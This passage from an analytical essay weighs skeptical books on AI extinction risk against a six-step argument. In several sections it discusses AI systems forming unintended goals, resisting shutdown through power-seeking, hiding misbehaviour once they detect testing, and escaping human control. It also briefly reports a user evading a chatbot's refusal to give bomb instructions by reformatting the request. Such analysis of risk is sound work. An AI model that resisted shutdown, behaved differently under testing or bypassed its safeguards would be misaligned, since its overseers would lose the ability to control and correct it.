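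The encryption case shows that governments can misjudge a technology, but one failed restriction doesn't mean that restrictions usually fail. AI may also have a bottleneck, since training the best models takes large numbers of advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure and concede that a few months' delay can help defenders prepare. They also admit that the US government is poor at the patient, cooperative work that resilience requires. If it can't do that work, resilience may fail after nonproliferation has fallen out of favor.

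Ohm instead objects that the power of a few companies and their investors gets too little attention. He considers their profits the obvious reason AGI might cause runaway harm. He thinks *AI Snake Oil* has an angrier tone on this subject than the later essays, which favor milder measures such as research funding and early warning systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor are turning the 2025 essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. They still describe it as work in progress on a list of their essays that runs to August 2026.

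### Where the historical analogy fails

History is a reasonable starting point for a forecast. Ohm thinks the phrase "normal technology" rightly puts the burden of proof on people who expect the coming decades to be unlike anything before. That rule is fair for most claims about technology but works less well for an irreversible disaster because, as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence.

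They also use history in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the essay on probabilities, they argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to AI extinction to support an estimate. In the later essay, they rely on electricity and the internet to argue that AI will spread slowly and stay under control. They could reply that they are describing the median outcome, which past technologies may predict well enough, without giving a probability for the worst one. But then the comparison is weak evidence about extinction, which is a worry about unlikely outcomes. The historical record also includes only technologies that humanity survived, since extinction would have left no one to record it.

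The analogy is weakest for AI research itself, where the stages of invention, innovation and diffusion almost merge. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants before they saw much benefit from electricity, but an AI company can use an improved programming assistant as soon as it has built one. Its employees already know how to use such a tool, much of their work is coding, and a failed experiment usually wastes computer time rather than endangering lives.

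The remaining limits are on invention, such as computing power and good ideas. These limits are real, since a thousand automated researchers can't finish a three-month training run in a day. But the history of electric motors doesn't show how tight they are, and direct tests are better evidence. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published a post titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. Two cases are not many, and the "yet" is a sensible qualification.

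Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis holds even if AI does learn to improve itself, because benefits and harms come from deployment and the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the system. That is plausible for a medical program that has to wait for hospitals to buy it. But a system that works inside the company that built it doesn't have to wait for customers, and may have access to the company's computers long before any product goes on sale. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow adoption. A system that turned against its makers could also do this.

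## Tests of model errors: Gary Marcus as critic of capabilities and advocate of regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor picture LLMs as one rung on a ladder that may lead to AGI. Gary Marcus doubts that this ladder reaches AGI. In 2012, when deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) was starting to win contests in image and speech recognition, he wrote in the *New Yorker* that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He still had the line in his lecture slides in 2023.

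Marcus also wants much stricter regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Many people who want strict laws expect AGI soon, and many who think AGI is far off see little need for such laws. Marcus thinks companies have given reason enough for strict laws by putting unreliable systems into wide use.

### Why he thinks neural networks are not enough

Marcus made his basic objection long before LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discusses a small neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. Suppose it is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so that it learns to answer 1010 when given 1010. When it is then given an odd number, 1111, it answers 1110, while a person who has noticed the pattern answers 1111. Every correct answer in training had ended in 0, so training adjusted the weights until the last digit always came out as 0. Marcus concluded that people, unlike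 networks of this kind, use something like the variables of algebra ("whatever the input is, repeat it"), which also work for cases nobody has seen.

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis extend the objection to deep learning, which they call greedy, opaque and brittle. It needs enormous amounts of data, its reasons are hard to determine, and small changes to an input can make it fail. One image program mistook a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator full of food and drink. Their main example for language comes from the children's novel *Farmer Boy*, in which a boy finds a wallet and asks a man whether he has lost one. The man slaps his hand to his pocket, and readers understand without being told that he is feeling for his wallet.

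Marcus and Davis argue that a program needs a model of the situation to understand that scene. The program would record the people and objects involved, how they relate and what causes what, and would reason about them with explicit rules. Older AI programs used rules that engineers wrote by hand, but they learned little from experience. Neural networks learn well but have no explicit rules. Marcus and Davis want hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic, that learn from experience and reason with explicit rules.

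LLMs made the argument about unfamiliar inputs harder to test. They train on so much text that most questions resemble something in it, and outsiders don't know what text the companies included. Marcus now places more emphasis on the false statements LLMs make with confidence. In the introduction to *Taming Silicon Valley*, which Leigh Bureau published as an excerpt, he uses a military phrase to describe generative AI: "frequently wrong, and never in doubt". According to Mind Matters, he and Davis regard getting AI to express uncertainty as one of the field's most important unsolved problems.

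### A riddle with one number changed

An old trick question asks whether a kilogram of bricks or a kilogram of feathers weighs more, when both weigh the same. Marcus asked ChatGPT a version with two kilograms of feathers. Publishers Weekly quotes its answer, that "1kg of bricks and 2kg of feathers weigh the same".

The test works because the riddle and its answer appear all over the web, while the altered version hardly appears at all. A system that relies on the resemblance to the riddle, instead of comparing the two weights, will give the riddle's answer, which is wrong for the altered version. The error therefore shows that a model can answer a familiar question instead of the one it was given. This matters to a lawyer or doctor with an unusual case that looks like a common one.

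One wrong answer doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Chatbot output is partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on the next try. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, someone who asks it twenty questions has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one error. A proper test would use many versions of the question, with different objects and weights, and ask each one several times. It would also include cases where the two weights are equal, so that a model couldn't pass by always calling one side heavier.

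Marcus also got around ChatGPT's refusal to give bomb-building instructions by changing the format of his request. A single success is stronger evidence here, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

Examples of model errors go out of date quickly, because companies train new models and fix embarrassing errors. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a list of fifteen problems that GPT-3 failed to solve. A year later GPT-4 solved most of them. In early 2025 Marcus published a new set of errors, made by the free version of ChatGPT. The post reports that o1, a model available for $20 a month, made none of these errors when given the same questions. Most people used the free version, so its errors were a fair guide to what the public was getting but a poor guide to what the technology could do.

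Marcus (2024) answered in *Gary Marcus: Taming Silicon Valley*, an excerpt from the book, that companies often fix published errors, but new ones "along similar lines inevitably pop up". This claim is about a type of question rather than a single question, so a tester can check it by writing new questions of the same type. It does not show why the errors occur. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander objected to inferring from silly mistakes that an AI lacks a "world model". He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who also got some wrong, and suggested that people have no neat model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. Marcus granted in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Alexander's argument was true as far as it went.

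By September 2026 Marcus was describing LLMs as "often spectacularly correct" but at other times "bafflingly wrong". Better average scores can't refute this criticism, because it concerns the worst answers. Such errors are a good reason not to let an LLM run a power station, but they are weaker evidence that LLMs can't lead to AGI, since capable people also make baffling mistakes.

### Whether newer models confirm his call for hybrids

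Developers have since changed LLMs in two ways relevant to *Rebooting AI*. They reward models for solving problems step by step, which produced reasoning models, and they connect models to other software. A current model asked to multiply two twenty-digit numbers can write a short program and have a conventional interpreter run it. The interpreter applies a multiplication rule that holds for every number, the kind of general rule the copying network lacked. Marcus sees such systems as vindicating the hybrid approach.

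Marcus has a point, since companies that had hoped larger networks would be enough now rely on symbolic tools. But the interpreter is old software that has no representation of wallets or pockets. The LLM still selects what to calculate and interprets the result, and engineers have not given it an explicit model of the world. A reasoning model's written steps are also just text that the same network produces.

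Mathematics provides the best comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with systems close to what Marcus had asked for. Neural networks proposed steps, and symbolic programs checked them or worked out their consequences. A year later DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with a less hybrid approach, using LLMs that wrote proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI said its model had used no tools.

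Symbolic checking remains useful for harder work. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a small conventional program can check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. If the proof stands, an LLM supplied much of the invention, and the symbolic part only checked the logic.

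This supports Marcus on reliability, because the checker lets people trust an argument too long for anyone to read. But it counts against his view that LLMs lead away from AGI. Nobody has such a checker for legal advice or medical diagnosis, so his complaint about reliability still applies there.

### Threats and sales tactics in Taming Silicon Valley

*Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) argues that generative AI is unreliable, that its makers act less responsibly than they talk, that they exaggerate what it can do, and that a few companies are gaining too much power. Marcus illustrates a change in corporate behavior by comparing two Microsoft chatbots. In 2016, the company switched off Tay within a day, after it began repeating Nazi slogans. After its new chatbot told a *New York Times* writer to leave his wife in 2023, Microsoft made minor changes and kept it running.

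Most of the threats in the introduction were already visible, including fake audio in election campaigns, cloned voices that scammers use to stage kidnappings, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and the use of artists' work without permission. For his Senate appearance, Marcus had a friend use ChatGPT to write a conspiracy story in which space aliens and members of Congress plot to keep humanity on one planet. It took a few minutes, and the story included invented officials and fake quotations from Elon Musk. The test shows that convincing falsehoods have become easy to produce, but not that they change many minds. Marcus is careful on this point, writing only that a fake recording "may have" turned Slovakia's 2023 election.

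In another chapter, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, Marcus (2024) starts with overpromising, which he traces back to the 1950s. His best-documented case is a Google video from December 2023 in which a chatbot seems to comment on a person's drawings as they draw. Google later admitted that it had made the video from still pictures and added the voice afterwards, but its share price had already briefly risen 5 percent.

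Marcus counts talk of extinction among the tricks because, he writes, it makes the product sound smarter than it is and distracts from harms such as misinformation. He notes that dozens of technology leaders signed a warning about extinction in May 2023, and that none appears to have slowed down. He also accuses companies of playing risks down, as when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed worries about misinformation. These accusations don't contradict each other, since LeCun and the people who signed the warning mostly worked for different firms. But if warnings and reassurances both count as manipulation, nobody can tell from a company's statements whether it means them.

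### What he wants governments to do

In the Senate in May 2023, Marcus asked for a safety review of AI products before wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration carries out for medicines. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, and public money for research on more trustworthy AI. *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), a Carnegie Council podcast interview with him, had already discussed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for international research. The book adds payment for artists, a right to refuse data collection, a share of companies' profits for people whose data they use, and possibly a universal basic income for those who lose their jobs.

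He also wants companies to be liable for the damage they cause. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that the right to sue might be enough without a new agency, because agencies tend to fall under the influence of the industries they oversee. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) recalls answering that lawsuits can take a decade, and that nobody knew how copyright law applied to AI or whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, covered chatbots. He compares AI with aviation, which has both safety rules and liability.

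Marcus's own argument weakens the comparison with medicines. A drug trial is informative because patients later take the same drug for the same illness. People use LLMs for almost anything, and Marcus says nobody can predict where they will fail. A review before release would miss many failures, so his proposal for monitoring and recall is more important.

### Extinction, catastrophe and pausing development

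In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, an undated interview with Behavioral Scientist, Marcus advised against dwelling on apocalyptic scenarios. In March 2023, however, he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This surprised some people who knew his work, but Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He did not expect AI to improve itself rapidly any time soon. He wrote that an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, and he was worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems with many users and access to other software.

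That June he told the Taipei Times (2023) that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. In the book a year later, he describes the worst case as mass catastrophes such as chaos in electrical grids, accidental war or robots running amok.

In July 2025, Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. Two months earlier, he had called outright doom vanishingly unlikely. Elon Musk's launch of Grok 4 changed his mind. Musk said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it, and his company could not stop the chatbot from praising Hitler. In Marcus's scenario, a reckless and very powerful person puts a poorly controlled AI, which need not be very smart, in charge of a worldwide fleet of robots.

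Marcus then reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, summing up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In December 2025, he said in Axios's *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* that LLMs can't really be aligned.

In September 2026, Marcus opposed a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he objected that the ban would be permanent, would bind only the United States and would focus on hypothetical dangers. He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. He preferred a rule that would let developers build more general and autonomous systems once they had convinced an independent authority that their safeguards were adequate.

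Six days later he called for a public boycott of generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) says he has lost faith in the government, and asks companies to stop building "incorrigible AI" and stop giving it internet access. By "incorrigible" he means any AI that people can't trust or align, while safety researchers usually mean a system that resists correction. He wants a deal with China so that a pause doesn't give China the lead. He sums up his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high".

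He continued his criticism through the autumn. On the day technology executives met President Trump, PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reported his objection to leaving safety to the companies. A week later, Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported his warning that AI will cause deaths. After a wave of hacks in October, Marcus (2026) added them to his list of harms in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, but conceded that the damage to employment had been more modest than some people expected.

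Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely because people are genetically diverse, live all over the world and would fight back. That is a good argument against the idea that one pathogen or one war would kill everybody. It doesn't cover a permanent loss of control, such as a dystopia that nobody could end, which also counts as an existential risk. His estimate of 3 percent also isn't especially low. It equals the median among the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and with eight billion people alive it implies an expected loss of 240 million lives.

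### Objections from both sides

Michael Rosen, a lawyer and fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds *Taming Silicon Valley* one-sided and poorly supported. In *AI in the Crosshairs*, published in the Washington Free Beacon, he argues that most of the faults Marcus lists come from people. For example, Google's image generator drew Black founding fathers because Google had given it bad instructions, which the company then fixed. Rosen sees little evidence that deepfakes do more harm than the distortions of ordinary media. He also thinks large companies welcome regulation that keeps out smaller rivals, and he would rather have industry associations set the rules.

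Rosen is right that Marcus gives better evidence for the supply of fake material than for its effects. Rosen is less convincing when he says that users have learned not to trust chatbots' answers without checking them. Lawyers had strong reasons to learn this after the Schwartz case, but hundreds of filings with invented citations followed.

Jeremy Ray Jewell, criticizing Marcus from the left in *Book Commentary*, considers his proposals well meant but expects that in practice they would serve the people already in power. He also doubts that a public used to piracy and to trading its privacy for convenience will support stricter rules on data. Marcus depends on public pressure, as the Kirkus review points out, and his call for a boycott increases that dependence.

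### Whether the doubts and the alarm fit together

In 2023, a colleague asked Marcus whether the pause letter would create unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence. Others have wondered how he can call the technology both overrated and dangerous. He answers that the machines are dangerous because they are unreliable, and that companies keep giving them more power to act. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) also uses unreliability to explain why the industry struggles to make a profit. The two views are consistent, since unreliability can make a product both less useful and more dangerous.

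The answer works for accidents, such as a wrong diagnosis or a false alarm in a military system. It partly works for propaganda, which needs to be fluent but not accurate. It fails for some of the catastrophes Marcus fears most, because those dangers grow as the systems become more capable. A model that gets the steps wrong is little use to someone making a pathogen, and breaking into a power company's network is a difficult task.

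Marcus's remedy has the same gap. He blames the randomness of LLMs and wants "determinism" to be the industry's central mission, because no search engine or route planner has broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment. But a deterministic program can be wrong in the same way every time. Epic's sepsis software lacked a chatbot's randomness, yet it missed two-thirds of the patients it was meant to find. Search engines are safe mostly because they can do little. Marcus also asks for AI that follows instructions "reliably and consistently". Such a system would cause fewer accidents, but it would also reliably follow a criminal's instructions.

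## Comparison of the texts: which arguments for extinction risk the books answer

Marcus wants AI that reliably follows instructions, which is close to what safety researchers mean by alignment, so he shares the worry behind step 3 of the six-step case, that training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend. The other skeptics say little about that step and mostly dispute steps 1 and 2, on how capable AI will become and how soon.

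In the table below, "argued against" means the authors give a reason for rejecting a step, and "accepted" means they treat it as true or as a real danger. "Mentioned" means they describe it without giving a reason to reject it. "Not established" means published excerpts, contents pages, interviews and reviews do not show whether or how the book treats the step.

| Step | *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | *AI Snake Oil* | *Taming Silicon Valley* | *The AI Con* | *The Reverse Centaur's Guide* |
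|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will pass human ability | argued against (part 2) | accepted (ch. 5) | not established | argued against (chs. 2, 6) | argued against (p. 149) |
| 2. It may do so fast | argued against (ch. 3) | argued against (ch. 5) | not established | not established | not established |
| 3. Training may give it unintended goals | not established | mentioned (ch. 5) | not established | mentioned (ch. 6) | not established |
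| 4. It would seek resources and resist shutdown | not established | argued against (ch. 5) | not established | mentioned (ch. 6) | not established |
| 5. It could defeat human control | not established | argued against (ch. 5) | mentioned (introduction) | not established | not established |
| 6. Safeguards must come first | not established | argued against (ch. 5) | accepted (policy chapters) | argued against (ch. 6) | not established |
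| Misuse by people | not established | accepted (ch. 5) | accepted (introduction) | mentioned (ch. 1) | not established |

Five of the nine "argued against" cells concern steps 1 and 2, and none concerns step 3. Almost half the cells are not established, so the pattern is clearest for *AI Snake Oil*. In Chapter 5, Narayanan and Kapoor devote about twelve pages to the ladder of generality and the speed of progress, four to the section headed "Rogue AI?", and five to a global ban and their alternative to it. They accept step 1, but only as a long-term possibility.

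Larson disputes step 2 in a chapter called "The Superintelligence Error". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better machine, which could do the same. Larson replies that no intelligent being, including humans, has ever designed a more intelligent version of itself. That is true, but it is weak evidence about software, because engineers routinely rewrite AI programs, whereas people can't rewrite their own brains.

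Doctorow disputes step 1. He writes that more computing power won't turn a program that guesses words into a superintelligence, and that "no horse is going to foal a locomotive". The comparison assumes that today's programs differ in kind from a superintelligence, which is the point in dispute.

### Unintended goals and resistance to shutdown

*AI Snake Oil* gives the fullest answer to step 4. The economist Jason Furman, reviewing the book on Goodreads, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's chapter on extinction "masterful" and reports their claim that a paper-clip-maximizing AI couldn't exist without human-like understanding. They are answering Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a powerful AI ordered to make paper clips turns the whole world into them. Presumably they reason that a machine able to outwit everyone would also understand that nobody wanted this.

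The objection works against a machine that misunderstands its orders. But a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist understands his victims. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells another version of Bostrom's story, in which the order is for exactly one million paper clips. The machine understands the order perfectly and makes the clips, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps acquiring resources to check.

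Kapoor and Narayanan also argue in their 2025 essay that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at small jobs, and its owners would correct it or switch it off long before they gave it important ones. This is persuasive about clumsy systems, but much less so about a system that behaves well because it can tell that someone is testing it. Kapoor and Narayanan treat that possibility as an important engineering problem for developers to solve.

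On step 3, Narayanan and Kapoor concede more than they dispute. Understanding AI quotes their conclusion on how to align a future superintelligence: "Until such AI is actually built, we just can't know for sure." A defender of the six-step case would agree and call this a reason not to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful in a later chapter. Boulter (2026), in *Review of AI Snake Oil*, quotes them as blaming gaps in the scientific understanding of AI on having "invested too little" in research compared with building it. If they are right, more research could help developers check what goals a system has, but it has not yet done so.

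Bender and Hanna named their sixth chapter "I'm Sorry, Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That", after a line spoken by HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is refusing an order because the crew plan to disconnect it, so the title is a joke about step 4. The journalist Christopher Wink's notes on the chapter, published as *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, record Bender and Hanna's complaint that the field of AI safety grew out of fantasies about "alignment" rather than systems safety engineering, the study of how accidents happen in complex systems such as aircraft. That may be a fair criticism of the field's habits, but an idea with a disreputable origin can still be correct, and the complaint gives no reason to think that training will produce the goals developers intend.

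The other three books offer less of an answer. The closest Larson comes is calling the future of AI "a scientific unknown". Doctorow writes that "a conscious being isn't a word-guessing app", but step 4 does not require consciousness. Marcus attributes dangerous behavior to error, not to any goal the system might have.

An answer to step 4 would have to address a simple mathematical result. Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, shutdown comes first only one time in ten, so nine times in ten the system does better by staying on, even if it has no survival instinct. In 2021 the researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved general versions of this result.

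The best reply is that developers don't pick goals at random. They reward models for being helpful and can reward them for stopping when told to, so a trained system may rank shutdown high. But this reply works only if training reliably produces the goals developers intend, so it needs an argument against step 3, and the table has none.

### Which rebuttals depend on slow progress

Someone who refutes step 1 can ignore the other steps, because the argument depends on a machine that surpasses people. But if such a machine is built, they have no reply left. Refuting step 5 or step 6 is harder, because it means assuming a very capable system exists and showing that people could control it or that the proposed safeguards are wrong. Such a refutation remains valid, though, however fast AI improves.

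Carlsmith's 2021 estimates show how much it matters which premise a skeptic rejects. He put the chance that powerful planning systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at 65 percent. The probabilities he gave his other five premises multiply to about 8 percent, which makes his total about 5 percent. A capability skeptic who accepts those five but puts the chance of such systems at 5 percent gets a total of 0.4 percent, which would rise to 8 percent once the systems exist. A takeover skeptic might accept Carlsmith's other figures, including the 65 percent, but give misaligned systems only a 2 percent chance of disempowering all of humanity, instead of his 40 percent. That total is about 0.3 percent, and it would rise only to 0.4 percent once the systems exist.

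Larson and Doctorow make the capability skeptic's argument. So do Bender and Hanna when they say there is no solid evidence that current research leads to general intelligence. Their claim could be correct in 2024 and wrong a few years later, in which case they would need a different argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the ladder of generality and learning from experience depend on slow progress. Their arguments about people who use AI and about protecting likely targets can still hold if progress is faster, though defenders would need time to fix the weaknesses they find. According to Furman, they also argue against a ban because better AI is a defense against dangerous AI, and a ban would only disarm one side. That argument holds however fast AI progresses, provided the defenders' AI is reliable.

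Narayanan and Kapoor limit how far ahead their argument looks. Their 2025 essay describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. They see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves too quickly for society to adapt. If they are wrong about takeoff, the essay's forecast of a gradual transition fails, though its control methods and its advice on resilience may still help.

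Marcus wants a safety review before companies release AI products widely, mainly because of everyday harm. His case for it would be stronger if AI systems became more capable but remained unreliable.

Arguments about machine minds also don't address misuse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a rogue artificial superintelligence (ASI) implausible and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power such a system would give people, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake because they take misuse more seriously than a machine revolt. Boulter notes that they end the chapter with vulnerabilities that exist without AI, including weapons of mass destruction and the fragility of democracy.

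In Chapter 1 of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe the Israeli military's use of a system marketed as AI in its assault on Gaza, so they take harmful use by states seriously. But according to Wink, they say the danger does not come from "some hypothetical extinction level event", and they compare AI tools not with nuclear weapons but with Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Yet worldwide surveillance that nobody could end would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction.

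### Opponents and sources

The main technical papers on step 4 are by Stephen Omohundro (2008), Bostrom (2012), and Turner and colleagues (2021). Carlsmith's report combines that step with the rest of the argument. The books mostly answer statements made to the general public.

Larson engages with older work, including Good's 1965 paper, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Kurzweil's forecasts. Marcus quotes executives and signatories of open letters, such as Musk, Altman and LeCun. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil* addresses "popular discussion of x-risk" (existential risk). This is reasonable for a trade book because voters and legislators mostly encounter the popular version. But a reader who finds the chapter convincing may not have seen the strongest form of the argument.

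In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Bostrom's 2012 paper to identify the view they oppose, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They do not respond to counterarguments point by point, which they say would make the essay "several times longer".

In the first chapter of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna name several people at Schumer's forum, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Stuart Russell. They rely on press reports for the range of p(doom) estimates, and they quote a tweet by Schumer but nothing that Bengio, Kaplan or Russell wrote. The book has sixty pages of endnotes, and a motto of their podcast is "always read the footnotes". But the works that Wink lists from Chapter 6 include no technical paper on why a system might seek power, though they do include Brian Christian's popular book *The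 Alignment Problem* and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

The books leave some arguments for extinction risk unanswered, partly by choice. In late 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, linked present harms to the concerns of the AI safety field. Bender and Hanna rejected the connection because, as Wink records it, "the two fields start from different premises". They start from civil rights and economic equality, and they regard the AI safety field's scenarios as fake.

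Critics of the AI safety movement also say that it gives them no definite argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that "no single text" unifies the community. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and write that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. Their complaint is fair about the movement as a whole, whose members disagree about a great deal. But Carlsmith wrote his report to set out what he saw as "the core argument", and numbered the premises so readers could dispute them one at a time.

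### The burden of proof

The skeptics answer only part of the case for extinction risk, and their main defense is that the burden of proof lies with people who predict something unprecedented. Until those people supply the evidence, the skeptics argue, everyone else may carry on as usual. Bender and Hanna ask for extraordinary evidence, and Ohm argues in Jotwell that the phrase "normal technology" correctly places the burden on those who predict a break with history. He allows that they may turn out to be right but says he is "not betting on it."

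Russell puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. In *Human Compatible*, as quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex, he allows that there could be reasonable objections to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, but writes, "I have yet to see such an objection." He collects the worst arguments of well-known AI researchers under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". His claim is about what would happen if someone built such machines badly. Larson can accept it and keep his own argument, which is that nobody knows how to build them. Both could therefore be right, which would leave open how worried a reader should be.

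The title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* raises a different objection, that no observation could show the stories to be false. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the essay's authors were accepting only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had anticipated this years ago. Neither side is wholly right, because a forecast of extinction is hard to test before the event, but some of the steps lead to predictions that researchers can check much earlier. Step 3 implies that developers will find trained systems pursuing goals nobody intended, and step 4 implies that some of those systems will try to avoid shutdown. If such behavior became rarer as models grew more capable, that would be evidence against the case for extinction risk.

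Doctorow has compared worrying about catastrophic AI with Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison would fit if the only reason for concern were a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but it doesn't fit an estimate of 1 percent or more, because governments spend money on much smaller risks, such as dam failures.

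Who bears the burden of proof also depends on the claim. Someone who says that AI will probably kill everyone has to support that, and so does someone who says that the danger is too small to justify special precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor take on a burden too, since they argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, probably by increasing inequality. To weigh that harm against the danger, a government would need at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is, and they have not tried to put numbers on it. Their preference for policies that help in either case is sensible, but it leaves open whether a government should also pause development.

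## Surveys and conduct: whether talk of extinction is marketing or a distraction

Most of the skeptics dispute the extinction argument and also claim that it spread because it sells AI products, draws attention away from harm that AI already does, or both. The argument could still be true if either explanation were right. But if warnings are advertising, readers have reason to discount what AI companies say about the danger, and if warnings crowd out other concerns, even sincere campaigners may be doing harm.

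### How the books portray people who warn of extinction

Bender and Hanna are the harshest about talk of extinction. Chapter 6 of *The AI Con* is subtitled "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense". Doomers expect AI to end humanity, and boosters expect it to bring abundance. According to Walters, Bender and Hanna distinguish the two but think doomers add to the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance. In Chapter 1, Bender and Hanna dismiss p(doom) estimates as "based in fantasy" and suggest that powerful people like the number because it lets them imagine themselves as heroes while they turn away from threats to actual people.

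They also use climate change to question doomers' sincerity. In a passage Walters quotes from Chapter 6, they write that people who cared about humanity's future would be working to "build political will to decarbonise", yet the industry keeps building larger models that use more energy. This is a fair complaint about executives who warn of extinction while expanding their data centers, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop the work that uses the energy.

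Marcus mainly criticizes companies. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, he writes that many of the large ones converged on a story of imminent doom, and that none has given "a plausible, concrete scenario" for how it could happen soon. He thinks the story drives up stock prices and has fooled major governments. But he signed the pause letter and later raised his own p(doom), so he can't think every warning is a trick.

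Doctorow calls catastrophic risk "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He starts from what he calls inevitabilism, the claim that AI will transform every company and that anyone who opts out will be left behind. The boom lasts only as long as investors and customers believe this. A warning that AI may soon be able to kill everyone also implies that it will soon be very powerful, so Doctorow thinks AI companies gain from such warnings. One of his examples of hype is General Motors, which bet that investors would see an old carmaker with a self-driving division as a fast-growing technology company. That is good evidence that firms exaggerate AI to raise their share price, but General Motors did so with promises rather than the kind of warnings Doctorow's claim is about.

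Narayanan and Kapoor are milder. In March 2023 they called the pause letter misleading because they thought it put speculative dangers ahead of real ones. In *AI Snake Oil* and the 2025 essay, they criticize other people's estimates of the probability of extinction and the policies those people propose, and spend much less time on motives. This makes their argument easier to assess, since it doesn't depend on guessing what anyone privately believes.

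### The charge of ideology

Some critics think the warnings come from an ideology. Timnit Gebru, one of Bender's co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna works. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging, and extropians were especially optimistic transhumanists. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world, and cosmists hope that humanity will spread into space and merge with machines. The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Effective altruists try to do the most good with a given amount of money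 or time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

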